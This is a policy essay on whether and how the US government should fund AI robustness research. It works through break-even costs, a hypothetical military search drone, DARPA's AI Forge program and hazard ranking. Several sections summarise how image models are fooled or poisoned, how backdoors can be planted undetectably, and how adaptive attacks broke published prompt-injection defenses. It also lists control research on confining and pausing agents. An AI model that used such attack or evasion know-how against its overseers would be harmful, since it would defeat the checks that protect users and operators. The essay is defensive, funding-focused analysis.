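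The analysts warned that these figures are approximate. Many of the 100 grants were unrelated to AI, so each year's estimate probably rests on a few robustness projects, and the estimates end before the chatbot boom. The Federation also counted about $20 million a year in NSF programs devoted to trustworthy AI (a broader category that includes fairness and privacy), out of nearly $800 million a year for AI research. If 6 percent of the $800 million went to robustness, the total was about $48 million a year.

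A single award can be small. *VERITAS project could change the way scientists secure AI* (Help Net Security, July 2026) describes a three-year, $896,000 NSF grant to a team led by Anita Nikolich at the University of Illinois. The team will test AI models used in scientific computing, scan model files for malicious behavior and teach students to spot poisoned data. A $10 billion program could pay for about 11,000 grants of that size.

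None of these figures covers defense research, such as DARPA's SABER program, so they understate what the government spends on making military AI robust, but they help in judging how ambitious a proposal is. Kraprayoon suggests that agencies could start by moving 5 to 10 percent of their existing AI research funds to security and assurance. Based on the 2025 non-defense total, that would be $165 million to $330 million a year. A $10 billion program spread over ten years would cost $1 billion a year, nearly a third of federal spending on non-defense AI research in 2025.

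### How much harm a program would have to prevent

Nobody can predict what $10 billion of research would discover. In such cases, economists can use break-even analysis, working out how much a program would have to achieve to be worth its cost and then judging whether that much is plausible. RAND, a nonprofit research institution, used this kind of reasoning in an October 2025 report on measures against AI risks, then did a break-even study of a major national investment in research on trustworthy AI. According to a March 2026 summary on the discussion site Society Speaks, RAND examined whether the investment could be justified across a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

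A simple version shows how the method works. Let $C$ be the cost of the program, $L$ the yearly losses from AI incidents without it, and $T$ the number of years over which it helps. The program pays for itself if it prevents at least a fraction

$$f^{*} = \frac{C}{L \times T}$$

of the losses. Suppose the program costs $10 billion and incidents would otherwise cost $50 billion a year for ten years. Total losses are $500 billion, so the program breaks even by preventing 2 percent of them. That sounds easy, and an advocate could stop there.

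The ease comes from the figure of $50 billion in annual losses. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson 2026), provides a comparison. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world and disrupted airlines and other critical services. Estimates put the cost at more than $5 billion for US firms and about $13 billion worldwide. AI did not cause that outage, but the outage shows what a very bad software failure costs. Losses of $50 billion a year would mean nearly four such outages every year.

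| Yearly losses without the program | Equivalent in CrowdStrike outages | Share a $10 billion program must prevent over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | Nearly four a year, worldwide cost | 2 percent |
| $13 billion | One a year, worldwide cost | 7.7 percent |
| $5 billion | One a year, US cost only | 20 percent |
| $0.5 billion | One in ten years, US cost only | Cannot break even |

Assumptions about timing matter less. If Congress paid the whole sum at the start and economists discounted later savings at 7 percent a year, the share of losses the program would have to prevent would rise from 2 percent to 2.8 percent. If the research took five years to have any effect, the share would be 4 percent, and with both changes it would be 6.8 percent. The kind of loss matters more, because robustness research does little about people who use AI that works well to commit fraud. If only a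 fifth of the $50 billion came from fragile or hacked systems, the program would have to prevent 10 percent of those losses.

Jackson describes the AI incidents recorded so far as mostly at the lower end of the cost scale, so the $50 billion is a forecast. The forecast may be a good one, since companies and governments are giving AI agents more to do every month. But whoever makes it largely decides whether the government should pay. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests a way to make the forecast less arbitrary. The federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants it to require the same for the most severe AI risks. The Pentagon could start by pricing a few specific failures, such as an enemy pattern that blinds every search drone in the fleet during the first week of a war.

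US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so if lives were the only benefit counted, a $10 billion military program would have to prevent 1,000 deaths to be worth its cost. That is more than 30 times the 31 deaths caused by the Patriot failures of 1991 and 2003. Dollars are an awkward measure in war because a blind drone fleet could also lose a battle, and no accepted price exists for that. Still, past accidents alone would not justify the expense. The military case depends on expecting AI to control far more weapons than software did in the past.

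A small chance of an enormous disaster would outweigh all these sums. The economist Charles Jones, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per American, more than a year's output per person. Jones finds that spending at least 1 percent of national output a year on the risk, or roughly $300 billion for the United States, can be justified in most of the scenarios considered. But the result depends on how much the spending reduces the risk, and it concerns AI that might kill a large part of humanity. Advocates can't use it to justify research on truck recognizers, which would do little to prevent such a catastrophe.

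### What companies might do without federal money

One economic objection is that companies already have a strong reason to make AI dependable, because customers leave when it fails. Brookings, another Washington think tank, made this point while arguing for a government role in *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), which warned that rushing untrustworthy models to market scares customers away. Kraprayoon agrees that companies need better security before they can sell to regulated industries. In *TPI Comments on Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), the Technology Policy Institute therefore wants the government to ask why the market might fail before spending anything, and to weigh other uses for the money.

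For chatbots and office software this objection is largely right. It is weaker when the customer can't see the failure, as is usually the case when an enemy causes it. It also depends on how AI companies make money, since different business models may create more or less demand for safety and security, as CNAS pointed out in May 2026. If the problem is weak incentives, the government could change them instead of paying for research. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* that voluntary commitments are only a start and that security will require enforceable standards and independent oversight. Standards cost taxpayers little, but like contracts, they can only require what engineers know how to do.

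Public money might also displace private money. If half of the $10 billion paid for work that companies would have done anyway, the break-even figure would rise from 2 percent to 4 percent. CSIS argues that public and private research complement each other because the government pays for early ideas and companies turn them into products. It cites the federal money behind early work on neural networks and computer vision. ARI cites the National Institutes of Health, whose spending raised the number of biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment.

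These precedents are encouraging, but they come from fields and decades in which private research spending was much smaller than AI companies' spending is today. Skilled people may now be scarce, and a grant used to hire an engineer away from a company's security team mostly moves research rather than adding to it. Kraprayoon's plan partly addresses this problem with a fellowship for doctoral students and other early-career researchers, at about $40 million a year including the grants they would manage. Training new people is the spending least likely to displace existing research.

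The Technology Policy Institute's second test, which compares the research with other uses of the money, is harder for the advocates to meet. Since retraining undid the effect of the radar reflectors, a team that could retrain the drone's recognizer within days might prevent more losses than a laboratory trying to develop a recognizer that never needs retraining. That is a reason to fund the retraining team first and to judge research proposals by what they would add to it.

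### The cost of waiting

Military leaders who want to move fast object to caution in general. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, set out the Pentagon's "AI first" policy in a speech at SpaceX headquarters. He named Cameron Stanley, who had worked on the Pentagon's Project Maven, chief digital and AI officer and announced a partnership with Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won’t allow you to fight wars". This account of the speech comes from MS NOW's *Hegseth shrugs at Grok scandals, partners with Musk’s generative AI model*, a hostile commentary that draws partly on NBC News. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, which warns against accelerating too quickly, reports that Hegseth had also told the Army to put AI into command and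 control at its theater, corps and division headquarters by 2027.

There is a serious argument for fielding military AI quickly. RAND (2025), in its review of that year's research, reported that some Army units had little experience with drones, partly because their leaders worried about losing or damaging them. A Pentagon directive then told units to overcome their "risk aversion". A unit that never flies its drones avoids accidents, but it will go to war without knowing how to use them. Fielding a system also shows its makers how it fails.

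A hypothetical example shows when the argument holds. Suppose a new system would save ten soldiers' lives a month but kill two through its errors, and that a year of further work would halve the errors over the following four years. Waiting would give up 96 lives, eight a month for twelve months, and save 48, so the army should field the system now. If the errors killed eight soldiers a month, waiting would give up 24 lives and save 192, so the army should wait. A commander who wants to move fast therefore needs to know the error rate, and one purpose of robustness research is to produce a believable estimate of it.

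The argument for speed is also more about approval rules than research budgets. Scientists can work on better recognizers while the current ones are in use. The government has pursued both speed and research. Five months after Hegseth's speech, DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge, which ARI takes as a sign that the administration sees the need for such research. The two compete mainly for money, since a dollar spent on a laboratory can't be spent on drones.

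### Whether managing risk wins the race

Jackson's paper answers the advocates of speed differently, arguing that managing risk is itself a way to win. Jackson starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some accidents are inevitable in systems with many closely linked parts. AI is entering many such systems, so Jackson expects damaging incidents to keep happening. On this view, the winner of the AI race is whoever gains the most over time after subtracting the damage from those incidents.

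Suppose one country fields AI two years before its rival and gains 100 units of benefit a year, of which incidents destroy 40. The rival gains the same 100 but loses only 20. The early starter has the larger total benefit for its first eight years, and after that the slower, more careful country has more. Jackson argues that even a modest advantage in handling incidents can decide the contest. Jason Matheny, then president of RAND, told a House committee in June 2023 that a major AI accident in the United States could erase the American lead, much as nuclear accidents had set back the acceptance of nuclear power.

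This argument is more convincing for an economy than for an army. Companies collect their benefits year after year, but a war may come while the early starter is still ahead. Jackson lists military power among the races that resilience would help to win, and an army whose drones can't all be blinded at once is clearly better off on the first day of fighting. But in Jackson's account the careful country wins because it has time to catch up, and an army may not have that time.

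Jackson also says that a lasting strategy depends less on how developers build models than on how people deploy them and on the systems around them. The paper's measures include looser links between systems and enough slack for someone to notice misbehavior before it spreads. The paper therefore supports the Commission's advice on limiting the consequences of failure more than it supports research into stronger models. An agency that accepted this argument would put some of the money into monitors, backups and ways to stop a failure from spreading, and would ask anyone proposing a more robust recognizer what the drone should do when that recognizer fails too.

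## Choosing what research to fund

A program manager at DARPA or NSF has a fixed budget, more proposals than it can cover, and little reliable information about which will work. The best guide is the record of earlier programs, which suggests that research on making recognizers harder to fool has progressed slowly, while research on attacking and testing them has produced tools that any contractor can use.

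### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training is the oldest defense still in wide use. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work follows. The developer sets a limit $\epsilon$ on how much any pixel may change and looks for model parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

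Here $x$ is a training picture, $y$ its correct label, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximization is an attack, in which the computer repeatedly nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the loss and trims any change larger than $\epsilon$. The outer minimization then adjusts the parameters so that the model gets the attacked picture right. With ten nudges per picture, training takes roughly eleven times as much computing as usual.

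Researchers usually measure progress on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 thumbnail pictures in ten categories, where an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Madry and colleagues' model got 87 percent of ordinary pictures right and 46 percent of attacked ones. Six years later, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached 74 percent against a tougher set of attacks (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024). They projected that more computing would raise the score slowly until it leveled off near 90 percent, partly because even people can no longer match some attacked pictures to their labels.

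That is real progress, but the search drone faces a different problem. Russian stripes change a truck's pixels by far more than 8 brightness steps, so training a recognizer against tiny changes doesn't particularly protect it from them. Training on attacked examples works best when developers already know what the attack looks like, as they did with RAND's radar reflectors. For the drone, it is probably better to spend money on a large stock of pictures of striped, netted and tire-covered vehicles than on gaining another few points on CIFAR-10.

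### Proving that an answer cannot change

Certified defenses come with a mathematical proof that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the model's answer. The proof covers every attack within that limit, including those nobody has invented yet. This is an advantage because new attacks have broken published defenses.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, developed the best-known method for certifying the robustness of large models. The method adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the classifier on each and returns the most common category. A small change to the picture shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the classifier's answers.

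Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the probability of the winning category and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. The answer cannot change as long as the total change to the picture (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) stays below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose the noise is 0.5, the classifier answers "civilian truck" on 90 percent of the noisy copies, and it answers "launcher" on the other 10 percent. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ about −1.28, so $R = 0.25 \times 2.56$, or about 0.64.

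This is a small radius. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, turning one grayscale pixel from black to white is a change of size 1, which is outside the guarantee. A roof patch 1.2 meters wide, seen from 120 meters, covers about 7 by 7 pixels, each with three color values. If the patch shifts every value by 0.5, the total change is $\sqrt{49 \times 3 \times 0.25}$, about 6.1, which is more than nine times the radius. Repainting the whole roof of a 7-meter truck would produce a change of more than 20.

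Developers can't easily stretch the radius that far. Adding more noise increases it but obscures the picture until the classifier fails. More agreement among the copies helps only a little. Even if the classifier gave the same answer for all 100,000 copies, the radius at noise 0.5 would be about 1.9 (at 99.9 percent confidence), and the drone would have to run its classifier 100,000 times for one picture. The proof also covers only the stability of the answer, so it can apply equally to a classifier that mistakes a school bus for a launcher.

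Other certificates deal with patches directly. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) covers parts of the picture with masks, placed so that at least one of them must hide any patch up to a chosen size, and checks whether the answers agree. On a standard test with 1,000 categories, it guaranteed the right answer for 62 percent of pictures against a square patch covering 2 percent of the image. The method works only if the masks leave enough of the object visible to recognize, so it can't protect against paint covering a whole truck, because a mask that large would hide the truck too.

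So certification is a poor choice for recognizing vehicles from the air. It is better suited to small networks with a few numerical inputs, such as a controller that takes height and speed and returns a steering command, because engineers can state in advance which changes to those inputs are possible.

### Limiting what poisoned data can do

Developers can protect a model from poisoned training data by limiting how much any one example counts. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training pictures into many separate groups, trained one model on each, and let the models vote. One poisoned picture can corrupt only the model whose group contains it. Suppose 250 models vote on a vehicle, with 180 for "launcher", 60 for "civilian truck" and 10 for something else. Corrupting a model can move one vote from "launcher" to "civilian truck", so an enemy needs at least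 60 poisoned pictures to change the result.

This guarantee can be used in a threat model because it is stated as a number of examples and holds whatever the poison looks like. But each model learns from only one picture in 250, which lowers accuracy. An enemy who paints a marking on hundreds of real trucks would also exceed the 60-picture limit within days.

Developers can instead inspect the finished model. IARPA's TrojAI program, which began in 2019, paid teams to build detectors for hidden backdoors. NIST tested the detectors by training large sets of models, putting backdoors in about half of them, and having each detector estimate the probability that a given model had one. Early rounds of testing used image classifiers, and later rounds used language models. Some detectors searched a model's parameters for statistical traces of a backdoor, while others tried to reconstruct the trigger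 by looking for a small change that pushed many different inputs toward one answer.

TrojAI was a solid return on funding because it gave researchers a shared test with hidden answers. Its detectors are harder to use on deployed systems. A detector that looks for traces of a backdoor in a model's parameters must first be trained on many clean and poisoned models of the same design, which an army with one recognizer from one supplier doesn't have. There may also be a theoretical limit on detection. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can insert a backdoor that no practical test can find by querying the model.

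For the drone, recording where each training picture came from would probably prevent more harm than either method. This is mostly engineering work, and a contract can require it.

### Combining learned models with written rules

Some researchers doubt that statistical learning can ever be dependable enough for weapons. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026), a report for the New Lines Institute, a think tank, quotes the National Academies, which called the gap between 95 percent and 99.99999999 percent reliability "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". Carchidi wants the government to fund neuro-symbolic AI, which combines learned models with symbolic AI, meaning facts and rules that people write down. Symbolic programs fail in situations their programmers didn't foresee, but in the situations they did foresee, the programs give the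 same correct answer every time, and an engineer can trace how they reached it.

One of Carchidi's main examples is a planning test from Arizona State University in which a program must plan how to stack blocks. In 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary problems but only 23.6 percent of those that needed at least 20 steps. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every problem. OpenAI's model is now two years old and its successors plan far better, so its scores are a poor guide to what learned models can do today. The argument about guarantees doesn't depend on those scores, because Fast Downward's answers are correct by design, and even a perfect test score can't establish that about a learned model.

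A hybrid recognizer for the drone could use a rule that checks the learned model's answers against the known sizes of vehicles. With the camera described earlier, a 12-meter launcher covers about 71 pixels from 120 meters up and a 7-meter truck about 41. If a strange pattern on a truck makes the model report a launcher, the rule rejects the answer because the vehicle is only 41 pixels long. The rule would still accept a plywood decoy of the right length. It also needs a correct outline of the vehicle, which usually comes from another learned model that an enemy can attack. A hybrid's reliability is limited by the step that turns pixels into the facts its rules use. Hybrids work best when software can check the whole answer, as when one program writes a mathematical proof and another verifies each line.

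Carchidi objects to the idea that engineers should accept errors in the learned part of a system and box it off so that the errors can't spread. If the box is so tight that nothing important depends on the model, Carchidi argues, there is little point in using it. That is true in the extreme case, but the drone's check on target coordinates is less restrictive. It limits where the weapon can strike, and the drone still needs the recognizer to find vehicles inside the search area.

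The proposed budget is $1.5 billion over five years, with $200 million in the first year, plus $80 million to $100 million for a new NSF institute. Carchidi calls the sums modest beside private investment, but they are large beside public spending. The five-year budget averages $300 million a year, about 9 percent of all non-defense federal AI research in 2025. Carchidi defends the gamble partly by noting that neural networks were once a long shot too, and that NSF supported the physicist John Hopfield's work on them in the 1980s. But neural networks succeeded, and many other long shots of the time did not. A better argument is that if nearly all private money backs one approach, a modest public stake in another is a cheap hedge.

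The Pentagon already funds a small amount of this research. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) describes a five-year, $7.5 million project, led from Rutgers University, that combines machine learning with rule-based reasoning and will test the resulting software on autonomous systems and emergency response. The $1.5 billion would pay for two hundred such projects. It makes sense to start with perhaps ten, on different applications, and expand the ones whose rules still hold when the learned part is attacked.

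### What earlier programs left behind

DARPA's largest test of the field was Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which began in 2019 to find defenses that would hold against broad classes of attack instead of one attack at a time. It did not produce a defense that a contractor could install and rely on without further work.

It did leave useful tools. Armory is a testbed that runs the same attacks against different defenses under the same conditions. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which IBM had started earlier, is a free library of attacks and defenses. APRICOT is a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places. In 2024 DARPA began passing results to the Pentagon's AI office. An engineer can therefore start attacking the drone's recognizer within days, without writing the attacks from scratch.

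Assured Autonomy, another DARPA program, assumed that a learned component would sometimes be wrong. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer et al., 2020) describes one of its projects, in which a neural network used a camera to steer a taxiing aircraft. Separate monitors kept the aircraft safe even when the network had defects, a design called runtime assurance.

The record of defenses for language models looks much like GARD's. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) designed an attack for each of eight published defenses against hidden instructions. All eight failed, and the attacks succeeded more than half the time. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) designed attacks against 12 defenses meant to stop hidden instructions and other manipulation of language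 models. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never worked, but the new attacks worked more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12 defenses.

The inventors had generally tested their defenses against a fixed list of old attacks, while the later teams studied each defense and looked for a way around it, as an enemy would. Researchers had reported the same problem with defenses for image classifiers in 2017 and 2020. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) concluded that another decade of such work might bring no meaningful progress. They noted that the field had not solved even the simplified problem of tiny changes to images, and that problems with language models are harder to define and evaluate.

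That is a strong reason to reject proposals for another all-purpose defense, unless they contain a new idea about why it would withstand attacks. It is a weaker reason to abandon the field, because without research on attacks, the Pentagon might have bought some of those 12 defenses based on their published scores.

### Better measurement

Papers can overstate how well both attacks and defenses work. Attacks on traffic signs worked far less often on real cars than in the original papers, and defenses for language models work far less often against a determined attacker than in their original tests. Each team tested under conditions that favored its own result. A program manager can correct for this by paying a different team to do the testing.

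Suppose a university receives $1.5 million to develop a defense. The manager could hold back $300,000 to pay a second team to spend three months trying to break the finished code. If the defense survives, that is far stronger evidence that it works than the inventors' own score. If the team breaks it, the government has spent a fifth of the award to find out and can stop before a contractor builds the defense into 500 drones.

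Measurement research is useful even when every defense fails, because commanders still need a credible error rate. DARPA's SABER program applies this kind of measurement to battlefield systems, but someone must also develop the methods, and a company has little reason to publish a test that its own product might fail.

### AI Forge

AI Forge is the government's current attempt to fund this research. DARPA took the program's research questions from a workshop in January 2026, at which eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies agreed on the main problems. The resulting 15 challenges fall into three "thrusts" of five, and the program will revise them every six months.

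The interpretability thrust is about understanding why a model acts as it does:

- finding which internal mechanisms cause a decision, so that operators can predict how the model will behave under stress
- tracing a failure that appears only after a long series of interactions, without access to the model's internals
- producing explanations automatically for different users, with checks that catch fluent but false ones
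- reconstructing why an AI agent chose a sequence of actions
- judging AI systems that do scientific research beyond the expertise of the people checking them

The control thrust is about keeping a system within its operators' intentions:

- building models that recognize their own uncertainty and stop to ask for guidance
- keeping a verifiable record of every component of a system, including code and data that other AI systems produced
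- confining agents in provably secure environments, for example so that they can't carry secrets between classification levels
- correcting or pausing an agent while it runs
- designing tests that predict performance in the field and estimate the risk of rare disasters

The adversarial robustness thrust deals with enemies:

- limiting the effect of poisoned training data that nobody can find
- adapting defenses to attackers who use AI to probe a system thousands of times a second
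- keeping a group of agents working when an enemy has taken over some of them
- protecting models that keep learning during use
- creating benchmarks credible enough to support certification

The list covers the threats to the search drone unevenly. A recognizer that could flag snow as unfamiliar and alert an operator would address the top-ranked threat, and better field tests would help with nearly all the threats. But no challenge specifically addresses the use of paint, covers or decoys against cameras, although armies already use all three. The list leans toward language models and agents, which are mostly what the companies at the workshop sell.

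The challenge on continual learning also starts from a debatable premise. DARPA argues that the benefits of learning directly from incoming data outweigh the risks, because periodic retraining is often too slow. For the drone, retraining within days on pictures that people have checked might be fast enough, and it gives the enemy fewer chances to poison the data. It would be better to have researchers compare the two approaches than to assume that continual learning is better.

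### How the awards work

In *AI Forge Program* (2026), its June request for information from universities, DARPA expected several projects a year, each lasting up to a year and costing $750,000 to $3 million or more. First-round budgets could not exceed $1.5 million, including labor and overhead but not cloud computing, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that operates the program's website.

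Each university may submit one five-page abstract per round, on one challenge. A governing council picks some teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and then makes the final selection. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, handles the contracts. Teams show their results to the council after 12 months and are encouraged to release their work under permissive open-source licenses.

These rules suit methods that help everyone, such as a better way to test recognizers, but not work on secret pictures of launchers, because the projects must be fundamental research. National laboratories and the Pentagon's federally funded research centers, which often have cleared staff, can't take part. Each university may submit only one abstract, so a university with four strong groups has to choose among them before any outside expert has read their ideas, although its researchers may join teams led by other universities.

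The Pentagon and NSF describe AI Forge as a $40 million program, according to a Pentagon announcement reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. If all of that money went to awards of the maximum size allowed in the first round, it would pay for 26 projects.

DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request, so there is plenty of interest. But in late August 2026 GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes, and its *AI Forge Research Forum* reported that the first round had closed and that the schedule for the next was still to come. NSF had said in June that the forum of universities, companies and agencies would launch in the summer, but in late October DARPA's program page still described the forum as something the program would establish. A few months' delay is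 normal for a new program, though it matters more when each project lasts only a year.

### Whether one year is long enough

AI Forge pays about as much per year as the Pentagon's longer university awards, and the main difference is that its funding ends sooner. The longer awards include those from the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative, which chose its latest 20 winners from 451 initial papers, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards*. NSF's AI institutes get more money for longer, according to the terms that the University of Southern California circulated to its researchers in 2023.

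| Award | Total | Length | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forge project, first round | Up to $1.5 million | 1 year | Up to $1.5 million |
| Pentagon multi-university award, 2026 | About $7.5 million | 5 years | About $1.5 million |
| NSF AI institute, 2023 terms | $16 million to $20 million | 4 to 5 years | About $4 million |

A year is enough to attack a published defense, build a data set of disguised vehicles or turn a red team's methods into a repeatable test. Short awards also limit losses when a defense fails its first serious test, because the government hasn't promised four more years of money. And AI changes so quickly that a plan written in 2026 may concern models nobody uses by 2029.

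Other challenges on the list are too large to finish in a year. Nobody knows how to reliably find the internal causes of a large model's decisions, or how to let a model learn from a battlefield without learning what the enemy wants it to learn. Few new doctoral students would learn the field, finish a project and publish it in 12 months. If a team needs four months to hire a researcher, it has eight months left to work.

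The timing of renewals makes this worse. New rounds should open about every six months, so a team that wants no gap in its funding has to propose its next project when the current one is half done, and it will be tempted to promise only results it is confident it can deliver. Teams may also choose problems that yield a good demonstration in a year, such as building a defense that only they will test.

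DARPA's reasonable answer is that the program aims at work that needs both the companies' models and computing power and the universities' research, so neither could easily do it alone. A year of access to a leading company's model may be more useful than five years without it. But DARPA can decide how long an award lasts separately from what access it includes. It could keep the one-year awards for attacks, data and tests, and offer three more years to the few projects whose results hold up when an outside team attacks them. Longer projects could still switch models along the way.

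### Signs that a portfolio is failing

The Pentagon has recognized that it often measures the wrong things. A review of its research system found that counts of activity and rates of spending help with financial oversight but don't show what a whole portfolio achieves, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. The department is now testing measures of outcomes for its own laboratories and research centers. A manager of robustness grants could watch for these signs:

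- The inventors of each defense are the only people who have attacked it.
- Scores rise every year on the same public test, but nobody has run the new methods on pictures from a military camera.
- Most projects defend against tiny changes to pictures, although paint, snow and software faults rank higher on the list of threats.
- Two years after a project ends, no weapons program uses its code, data or tests.
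- Every project reports success. In a program that calls itself high-risk, some should fail, and the manager should be able to name the ones that stopped early.
- Each six-monthly revision replaces questions that nobody has answered with questions about newer models.
- Contractors keep buying defenses that funded researchers have already broken.

The last of these calls for a different remedy, because the research has worked but the buyers haven't heard of it. A manager who finds this problem should next fund efforts to get test results to the people who write drone contracts.

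## Assessing the risks with people from several fields

Robustness research can take years to reach a weapon, and the armed forces will buy drones in the meantime. Someone has to judge whether a particular system is safe enough to field with its current recognizer. The Commission wanted experts from several disciplines to assess the risks together.

The search drone belongs to a fleet of 50, each armed with two munitions, so the fleet can fire 100 before anyone reloads. All 50 run the same recognizer, with identical parameters. Each drone flies one sortie a day, passes about 100 civilian vehicles per sortie, and wears out after 100 sorties, so the whole fleet flies 5,000. When the recognizer reports a launcher, an operator looks at the picture and decides whether to approve a strike.

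### What each expert would miss

Suppose farmers in the search area haul irrigation pipes on long trailers every April. An operator who has served there knows this but has no reason to think it matters. The machine-learning engineers know that their training pictures include no loaded trailers but don't know about the pipes. Someone needs both facts to predict that the drone may report dozens of these trailers as launchers each spring.

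| Expert | Brings | Would probably miss alone |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | How crews really fly the drone, and what normal traffic looks like | That a recognizer can work for 30 flights and fail on the next because the light has changed |
| Machine-learning engineers | Where the training pictures are thin | What the rest of the drone does with a wrong answer |
| Safety engineers | How a small fault can lead, step by step, to a death | Failures that someone causes on purpose |
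| Security testers | How an enemy would fool or hijack the drone | Dull accidents that need no attacker |
| Lawyers | Whether a strike would be lawful, and who has to approve it | That "95 percent accurate" may be worthless in the village in question |
| Human-factors specialists | How tired people read screens, and when they stop checking | That the picture on the screen may be misleading |

Good security testers for AI are scarce. Horvitz and colleagues, in the paper behind the Commission's chapter, suggest that a military service or intelligence agency share a community of red teams across its AI projects. A shared team would know less about any one drone, which is another reason to include the drone's operators in the risk assessment.

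### What the Commission's advisers asked for

Horvitz and colleagues want the assessment to begin before an agency develops or buys a system. A diverse group should analyze the hazards and consider privacy, human rights, the law of armed conflict, security, and the chance that someone will leak, steal or weaponize the technology. If the requirements look hard to meet, the agency may have to reconsider whether to use AI for that purpose, which costs less to do before the system is built.

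They also want agencies to prohibit some outcomes in advance. Policy would set prohibitions for every system, developers would add others for their own, and engineers would turn these into logical limits on what the system can do. For the search drone, the group might write "no munition lands outside the search area" and "no munition lands on a civilian vehicle". The drone's check on target coordinates can enforce the first, but the second depends on the recognizer and an operator who may be tired. The group should mark which prohibitions have a mechanism to enforce them.

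Some choices that look technical are about whose lives to risk. The recognizer gives each vehicle a score, and developers set the threshold above which the drone reports a launcher. Suppose the fleet passes 5,000 civilian vehicles and five launchers in a day. With a low threshold, it finds 90% of launchers and misreports one in 500 civilian vehicles, so on an average day it reports 4.5 launchers and ten civilian vehicles. With a higher threshold, it finds 70% of launchers and misreports one in 5,000 civilian vehicles, so it reports 3.5 launchers and one civilian vehicle. A missed launcher may fire on friendly troops, and a false report may get a family killed. Engineers can calculate this trade-off, but that gives them no special authority to decide it. Horvitz and colleagues want a person or organization to make such choices openly, record the thresholds, and let qualified experts review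 them.

Their list of documents covers the origin of the training data, the system's intended uses, its connections to other systems, how developers tested it, and when it needs testing again. The drone, for example, would need new tests if it moved from dry ground to snow. But the paper warns that an enemy who gains access to the audit trail may learn how the algorithm works.

### Ranking the hazards

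The advisers' list covers what a group should consider but not how to rank what it finds. Pentagon programs do that with the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard usually called MIL-STD-882E. The current version is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), an amendment called Change 1. Slides from a 2024 conference of the defense industry association NDIA report 62 gaps in the standard and describe plans for an edition F, subject to approval. However, the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement dated May 1, still refers to edition E.

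The standard sorts hazards into four severity categories. A catastrophic hazard (category 1) could cause a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical hazard (category 2) could cause a permanent partial disability, put at least three people in the hospital or cause a loss of at least $1 million. A marginal hazard (category 3) could make someone miss a day of work or cause a loss of at least $100,000. Hazards below those thresholds are negligible (category 4). The categories also take serious environmental damage into account.

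Probability has five levels, plus a sixth for eliminated hazards. The numbers below are examples from the standard, and a program may replace them.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, frequent: 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B, probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C, occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
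| D, remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E, improbable: under 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The assessed level of a risk determines who may accept it. A program manager can accept a low or medium risk, but a serious one goes to the program executive officer and a high one to the service's top acquisition official.

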